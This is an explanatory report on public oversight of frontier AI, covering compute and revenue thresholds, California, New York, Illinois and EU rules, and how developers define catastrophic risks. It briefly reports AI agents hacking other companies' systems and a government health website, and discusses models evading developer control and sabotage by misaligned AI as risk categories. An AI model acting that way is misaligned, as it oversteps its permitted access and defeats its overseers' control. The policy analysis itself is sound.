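# Public oversight of frontier AI models, and the part developers play in defining the risks

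## What public oversight of frontier AI means and how it arose

Public oversight of frontier AI is the supervision by governments of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that make them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability at the time, so a frontier model from 2023 would not count as one now. Few companies can afford to train one. The best known of these companies, usually called developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An oversight regime consists of the rules, public bodies and powers through which a government supervises developers. As of December 2026, these regimes are new and differ between jurisdictions. California and the European Union have binding law in force, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the US federal government works mostly through voluntary arrangements with the companies.

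### Why governments look at the model itself

Most safety law applies to particular uses of a technology. Banking regulators oversee a bank that scores loan applicants with AI, and health regulators oversee a hospital that reads scans with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for supervising the model as well. One reason it gives is that dangerous abilities can appear without anyone having planned or noticed them. Language models seemed to pick up modular arithmetic and question-answering in Farsi rather suddenly as they grew (how suddenly is disputed), and users kept finding new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. Safeguards on a released model also fail, because people keep finding wordings that get round them. Models also spread, as happened when Meta gave researchers restricted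 access to its LLaMA model in February 2023 and users posted it on several public websites within a week. A rule for hospitals or power stations would have applied to few of the people who downloaded it.

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. This definition depends on a model's potential danger rather than its rank among other models. The word "could" matters because much of what they proposed has to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

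Regulators therefore need a measure they can calculate in advance, and the usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as an initial threshold for identifying frontier models, which may have been more than any model had used at the time. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of the time, would take about 3,000 years to perform that many, while 10,000 such chips would take just under four months. Compute is a rough guide to a model's capabilities because better data or algorithms can get more out of the same amount.

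An evaluation is a test of a model. It may test the model's ability (can it break into a simulated company network?), its behaviour (does it try to break in when nobody asked it to?) or the strength of its safeguards (does it still refuse when a user words the request cleverly?). Developers publish their testing plans in a safety framework, which lists the severe risks they test for, the results that would lead them to act, and what they would then do. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, well before any law required it.

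A check at release can come too late or never happen, because a developer may use a model inside the company, for instance to write code, before or without offering it to the public. This practice is known as internal deployment. Someone can also steal a model before its release. If a developer releases a model by keeping it on its own servers and letting customers send requests, it can still monitor, restrict or withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds, anybody with suitable hardware can run and alter this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

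### The three jobs of a regime

Anderljung and colleagues thought that any regime for frontier models would need at least three building blocks, and their scheme is still a handy way to read the laws that followed:

- Setting safety standards. Developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives work out what careful development involves, and a government may later turn the result into law. The paper's own starter list included risk assessments before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions that follow from the assessed risk, and continued monitoring afterwards.
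- Giving government visibility. Officials need to know who is building what and how it behaves. They can ask for voluntary disclosure, require reports, send in auditors, or protect employees who come forward with safety concerns.
- Securing compliance. The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority that can investigate and fine, to licensing, under which a developer needs permission first.

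The functions of oversight depend on one another. The power to fine is of no use to an authority that cannot detect breaches. Reports are of little use if nobody has settled what a good one looks like, and a standard that requires tests nobody yet knows how to run will produce only paperwork. Oversight regimes therefore tend to be as strong as their weakest function, which for frontier AI has usually been visibility.

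The paper's authorship is a small example of the problem it describes. Three of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though this did not mean their employers endorsed it. In 2023, a good share of the people able to write such a paper worked for developers. The paper still concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments would have to step in, so it would be unfair to read it as a company brief. It also acknowledged that regulation can strengthen the leading firms.

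### Who knows what

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The staff who built the model also write the test questions, or hire the people who do. They choose whether to test it with its refusals switched off, how many attempts to allow, and how good an answer must be to count as alarming. They run the test first, and may change the model and run it again. A public official then reads in a summary that the model scored below the threshold. She cannot tell from that whether the questions were unreasonably hard, whether more attempts would have raised the score, or whether an earlier version did something frightening.

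The regulated firm knows far more about the risk than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. Every regulated industry has some of it. But a car regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, using methods that engineers have refined for decades. Drug companies are a closer parallel because they run the trials of their own products, but those trials measure outcomes, such as survival, that doctors outside the company understand well. The science of measuring the risks of frontier models is new. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked a comprehensive set of methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. Three years later, Business Standard's *US AI accord* still described the developer as potentially both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology.

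Developers' advantage over governments in knowledge of AI has limits. Developers often don't know what their own models can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once remarked that a company has to put a model in front of a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. On certain dangers, the state probably knows more than any company. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks, has knowledge of cyberattacks that no AI developer can match, and a government that relied on developers for everything would waste such knowledge.

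Still, the gap may be widening. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, argued that more powerful models are harder to oversee because their behavior is harder to explain. If she is right, outsiders with limited access will have this difficulty before the developers do.

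The standard worry about an ill-informed regulator is regulatory capture, in which regulation shifts towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. This can happen without bribery, because an official who cannot judge the evidence herself has little choice but to rely on someone else's judgement, and the firm's is the most readily available. Anderljung and colleagues warned that limited expertise could lead to information asymmetry and then to capture.

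### From promises to law

The first proposals were among the most drastic. In the first half of 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, called for a licensing regime, and so did Sam Altman of OpenAI when he testified before a Senate subcommittee that May. Congress did not create one. The White House instead secured voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). These commitments never had legal force. President Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that required companies to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to CGTN (2026).

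In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, each promising to publish a safety framework. The commitments are not legally binding, and governments have since lost some interest in the forum. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings turning away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. CSIS still sees a consensus forming that developers should be required to write, follow and publish safety frameworks, and most of the laws below contain some version of this requirement.

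The European Union's regime has the widest reach. Its AI Act, a binding regulation, has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they meet those duties.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one he later signed, and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Reuel, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposed an approach called "trust but verify". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the failed bill, then reworked another bill, SB 53, around transparency and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has bound large developers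 since January 2026. The reasoning behind SB 53 is the clearest statement of the case for relying on developers. Because they hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence when acting early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting risks serious harm, but insists that SB 53 should not be the final step. California's government seems to agree, since on 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for further safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes these as an attempt to close a gap in federal oversight.

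New York and Illinois have followed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature first passed in June 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

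Federal policy has been harder to classify. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, which it called "government overreach". In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), pressed the administration to release the framework so that Congress could take it into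 account when legislating. It is less clear whether developers feel free to decline. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, the administration turned to the companies again. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 3 December, the companies agreed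 to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

On 10 November, the Australian government announced mandatory duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The same day, it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan has no draft law, thresholds or starting date.

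Legislation from the US Congress may yet supersede all of this. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim and colleagues identify three serious proposals, the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Trump remains president, and 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto, so *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) is probably right that the scope and timing of any legislation are uncertain.

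The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside the companies, one of the most direct ways a legislature could try to narrow the gap between what developers and governments know about AI models. Until a law like it passes, officials in Sacramento or Washington who want to know what a new model can do will usually start from the developer's own account of its own tests. It is unclear whether a government can oversee models that it knows about mainly through their developers.

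## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A law has to define which developers it covers, because a developer outside its scope has no obligations under it, however good the rest of the law is. Legislators would like to cover every company whose models could do severe harm and no others. In practice, they use the compute that goes into a model, the size of the company, or the money it spends as a proxy for that potential. Some rules also let officials consider what a model can do.

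### Compute

Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve the chips well in advance, so they know early whether they will cross a compute threshold. *Recital 112*, a part of the EU AI Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that the Act relies on this.

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" by default, which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk" and brings extra duties (EY, 2025). According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model does not belong in the class.

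The US states set their threshold ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training one, whether or not it releases the model. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, used it too, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

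No research shows that models above the 10^26 threshold are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, defended the number as a rough way to capture models that came after GPT-4.

### Revenue and spending

A compute test alone would put the same duties on a start-up as on Google, so the states added a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it). In California, a large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A smaller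 frontier developer has far fewer duties. It must publish a short notice with each new model, including details such as the release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In both California and New York, the clause on civil penalties names only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would not face those penalties.

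Political bargaining shaped these figures. Legislators first added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Removing the Attorney General's power may matter more than raising the revenue threshold, because the bill's scope can now change only as fast as the legislature acts.

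Revenue is also an odd measure of danger, because a company with patient investors can train a very powerful model before it sells much. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) looks at costs instead. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

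Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) uses a lower compute threshold, more than 10^25 FLOP, and covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

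Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers in them. With "and", the second test can only shrink the group selected by the first. Anthropic uses "or", which brings in companies with big research budgets and few customers that the states' revenue test leaves out.

### Testing what the model can do

A more direct approach is to measure the model's abilities. The EU has a version of this in force. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if evaluations show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, and its kinds of input and output. A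 developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 also selects models by capability. ARI and Anthropic both discuss possibly using a capability test later, and ARI wants the regulator to adopt one when there is a workable definition.

If a law covers models based on their abilities, somebody has to test a model before anybody knows whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to the law. They add that some dangers may emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine. The EU's mixed design reduces the first problem because the presumption applies to developers above 10^25 FLOP whether or not they look for dangerous abilities. Only developers below that threshold can still benefit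 from not looking.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and later joined the White House science office. They would prefer a law that defines its coverage by company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They offer the figure as an illustration.

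They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better at many tasks when given more time to reason. A threshold for training compute doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it.

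Training compute is also hard to count. Developers use models to generate artificial training data, and it is unclear whether the compute for that belongs in the total. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether to count the repeated work twice. If a model above the threshold helps invent a way to build models with much less compute, lawmakers also need to decide whether a successor built that way is covered. SB 53 settles how to treat fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't address these other cases. States could treat them differently, and a developer near the threshold would have reason to prefer whichever rule kept it below.

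Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or run hundreds of small models together, each below any threshold. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different because a maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for drug regulators to start from the product.

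A company-based law would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and recombine their models, and SB 53 requires a fresh report only for a new or "substantially modified" model. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models.

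One objection they raise themselves is that a company could split its research budget among subsidiaries to keep each below the spending threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, for example with the common-control tests of banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. This seems right for companies whose books American authorities can inspect, but less reassuring for a group spread over several countries.

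The other objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a test based on high spending would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

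A dollar threshold will also become outdated if better methods make it cheaper to train a dangerous model. Its supporters expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do. That is plausible, but the industry has surprised people before. Regulators would still have to decide which of a company's models to examine first, and compute is a reasonable way to choose.

The state laws already contain part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and some of its duties concern the whole company, such as its internal governance and its security for unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this sort of hybrid a possible intermediate step.

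### Three developers compared

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Developer A has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends well over $1 billion on research, including more than $100 million on training. Developer B has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP but earns only $60 million a year. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research and $400 million on training. Developer C has little money and trained its model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and C has published the weights.

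| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act presumption: over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act: Commission decision | Not needed | Not needed | Possible |
| State laws, lighter duties: over 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| State laws, full duties: also over $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| ARI: at least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million on training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion on research | Yes | Yes, through research | No |
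| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: over $1 billion on research | Yes | Yes | No |

B has the largest model of the three, yet the state laws don't require it to publish a safety framework. If B kept the model for its own use, it wouldn't even have to give California the short notice, which is required only when a developer makes a model available to others. Only large developers must submit regular summaries on internal use, so California might learn nothing about B's model until a serious incident occurred or an employee came forward. Even if B's sales rose sharply in February, it would not count as large until the following January. SB 1047 would have covered B if at least $100 million of its training bill was spent on its big model.

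C meets none of the automatic tests. The Commission could still designate its model, but strong cyber ability might not be enough, since the model would be compared with the capabilities or impact of models above the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Recital 111 describes an overall assessment, and cyber skill would be only part of it. C also has no duty to announce a training run below the threshold, so officials would probably hear about the model after people had downloaded it.

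### How a scope goes stale

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need 10^26 a year later, about 3.3 × 10^25 after two years, 1.1 × 10^25 after three, and under 4 × 10^24 after four, less than half of what C used. The compute needed would fall below the states' threshold within two years and the EU's within four.

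A regulator can watch for this by testing popular models below the compute threshold against the weakest models above it. If the smaller models do as well on, say, simulated cyberattacks, the threshold is too high for that danger. A threshold that is too low is easier to spot. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, and the rules end up covering many firms that are not at the frontier. For these reasons, ARI wants the regulator to review its threshold on a fixed schedule.

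Compute-based definitions may also leave out developers who modify other companies' models. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute. A firm that adds a little training to another company's open-weight model probably falls outside this definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. It is sensible to exclude a hospital that adapts a model to summarise patient notes, but less sensible to exclude someone who trains the safeguards out of a powerful model.

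A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and get a more capable model than you would expect from the compute used to train it. An implausibly good model from a small training run is therefore a warning sign of distillation. Anthropic's framework would set up channels for developers to report attempts to copy their models in this way, which would provide more clues.

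A company cannot easily avoid coverage under the state laws by splitting up, because revenue counts across affiliates. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Two supposedly separate firms that share researchers, chips or model weights would deserve a closer look. However, a lab would not have to count the revenue of an investor that does not control it.

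Unreleased models are the hardest to notice from outside. ARI would apply its standards to both internal and external use. Under the state laws, a compute threshold can cover an unreleased model, but officials still have to find out that the training run took place. They could compare a developer's chip purchases and cloud bills with the models it has declared, if they had a right to see the bills. Staff could also tell them about a training run, and California's whistleblower protections cover risk staff at frontier developers of any size.

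In most of these cases, the developer does the calculations. Revenue and spending appear in accounts that auditors know how to read, but nobody has comparable experience auditing training compute. California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether outsiders can verify who meets the definitions. A threshold that only the developer can check is close to voluntary, so this may be the most useful part of the review.

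### Whom a narrow scope favours

Small firms clearly benefit from the coverage rules, as legislators intended. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. New York, unlike California, also exempts accredited universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

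Covering few companies also helps the regulator, because a small office can get to know each one properly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same argument for a high spending threshold, which they say concentrates scarce government expertise where it is most useful. The choice of who is covered also has effects well beyond one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard in practice.

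A regulator that deals with only five to eight companies has few others to compare them with. If two of them say a safety practice is impossible, the regulator may have no evidence from other companies to contradict them. New York will also recover the costs of its oversight office from the large developers. These conditions give each company an influence over its regulator that a single bank or drug maker rarely has, though they don't mean that officials will be lenient.

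A developer may have the same interest when it proposes the scope itself. Anthropic's proposal would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals. Unlike the full duties of the state laws, it would also bind a well-funded newcomer such as B. This seems like good policy given the size of B's model, but it would also deny B a cost advantage over Anthropic. The proposal should be judged by whom it covers.

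On that basis, the states' revenue test is the weakest of these tests. Adding research spending as an alternative would fix most of its problems with little added burden on start-ups. Such a law would still not cover C. That would require officials who have the power to designate individual models and can identify a dangerous one before its weights are online.

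## Defining the dangers and setting the thresholds

A developer covered by a law needs to know which dangers to look for and what to do when it finds one. A fear such as "somebody could use AI to start an epidemic" is too vague to act on. Turning it into a rule takes five choices: which kind of danger the rule covers, how the harm would happen, what a model would need to be able to do, how to test for that ability, and which result triggers a duty. Legislators usually choose the kind of danger, and developers make most of the other choices.

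### From a feared harm to a rule

Biological weapons appear on almost every list of risk domains, the classes of danger that a framework or law names. A legislature can list them without much technical help, but developers did so first. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of Anthropic's safety framework by the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published its own in 2023. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU.

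Somebody then has to describe the path to harm, which specialists call a threat model, by setting out who the attacker is, what they lack, and which of their problems an AI model could solve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current safety framework, describes two such paths. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, get serious help making and using a known type of chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a well-funded team uses a model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred leading experts, and develops a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The safeguards needed depend on the path, because a filter that stops an amateur may not stop a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs.

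The EU Code of Practice also leaves this work to developers. Companies that sign it must write scenarios for each risk they identify, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, points out that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no private company can replicate, so officials could help with the scenarios for weapons.

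A capability threshold is the level of ability at which safeguards or other duties begin. For amateurs, Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "significantly help" them, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. SB 53 also leaves this decision to the company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law doesn't set any.

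Tests for such an ability range from written questions about virology to laboratory trials that compare volunteers with and without a model's help. In the post announcing its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, though passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out by the time such a trial finishes.

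The last choice is the result that triggers action, and small differences in wording can change whether a rule applies. Suppose 4 of 40 volunteers complete a task without a model and 8 of 40 complete it with one. The doubled success rate would trigger a rule set at "twice as likely" but not one set at "three times as likely". With so few volunteers, the true effect could also be anywhere from about 5 percentage points worse to about 25 points better. A developer could honestly report either that it found no statistically significant effect or that it cannot rule out a large one. Which of these matters depends on whether the developer has to show that its model is safe or somebody else has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic says that it has applied the stricter safeguards in such unclear cases, but SB 53 does not require other developers to do the same.

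More exact thresholds can still be hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress at least doubles for reasons that probably include such automation. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, their effective computing power grows 9-fold a year. At double speed, they would make two years' progress in one, and it would grow 81-fold. To apply this second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the extra speed came from new staff or chips. Anthropic has the internal data to attempt this, but a regulator would have to ask for it.

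### What the lists contain

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

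Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use, with a judge's approval, only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

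The figures have a different effect in each text. In California, they determine which risks a large developer must assess and write about, so a lower figure would mean more paperwork. In Anthropic's bill, they limit the government's power to stop a model. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that uses a similar scale of harm. Fortune (2026) reported that it would protect frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill. In its blueprint, published less than two months later, OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

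The EU Code is broader. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code, and their early versions put infringement of fundamental rights in the first group, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final text puts it in the second, where developers have more freedom to decide which risks apply to their models.

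| Danger | Anthropic's scaling policy | SB 53 | EU Code, always assessed | OpenAI's blueprint | ARI's blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill, power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and explosives | No |
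| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, and misalignment | Yes, and misalignment | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimum harm in figures | None | Over 50 people or over $1 billion | None | None | None | Over 50 people or over $1 billion |

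Other developers' frameworks cover different risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the table, "misalignment" means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The widest disagreement is over AI that automates AI research. OpenAI calls the fuller version, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, "recursive self-improvement" and says it may become the defining governance challenge of the coming decade. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated research, and its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) lists it among four risks that governments should make developers test for. The bill's power to block models, as the press has described it, does not cover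 automated research, possibly because the June framework treats it mainly as something that makes the other three dangers arrive faster. But if automated research does speed them up, the government could block a model only after one of those dangers had become imminent, when it might have little time to act.

SB 53 contains no calculation to explain the figure of 50 people. An earlier draft had a threshold of more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Any such figure is partly arbitrary, and legislators could reasonably have chosen either. A bigger gap is that the law has no figure for how likely the harm must be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 20,000 deaths and a 1 in 2 chance of 40 deaths both amount to 20 expected deaths, but only the first can be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and then only if somebody decides that 1 in 1,000 is "material".

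The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main proposal in the US House of Representatives, copies most of California's definition and adds a safety standard. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Economists would usually frame the problem this way, but it requires a forecast of the benefits, and developers tend to make optimistic ones. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer that could credibly promise $5 billion in benefits would pass, even if its customers received the benefits and other people suffered the damage.

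### Two invented cases

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to attack the computer systems of a chain of hospitals. Twelve patients die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the hospitals lose $300 million. The attack falls below both of California's thresholds. Because the law does not add deaths and dollars together, an attack with 49 deaths and $990 million in damage would also fall short.

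How the criminals used the model matters even more. If they directed the attack closely, it probably falls outside SB 53's definition however many people die, because the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophes, since a hospital's computers are just as hard to restore when a human directs the attack. The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap by adding help with "cyber weapons" to the list. Press descriptions of Anthropic's bill mention cyberattacks without this condition, but Baker Botts notes that the bill borrows from California's laws, so its full wording may be narrower.

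If the model had instead escaped its developer's control and attacked the hospitals by itself, the developer would have to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. A loss of control that causes even one injury triggers this duty. The FRONTIER Act would not require an injury. Under either text, officials would hear about many events far smaller than a catastrophe, provided that developers recognise when they have lost control of a model.

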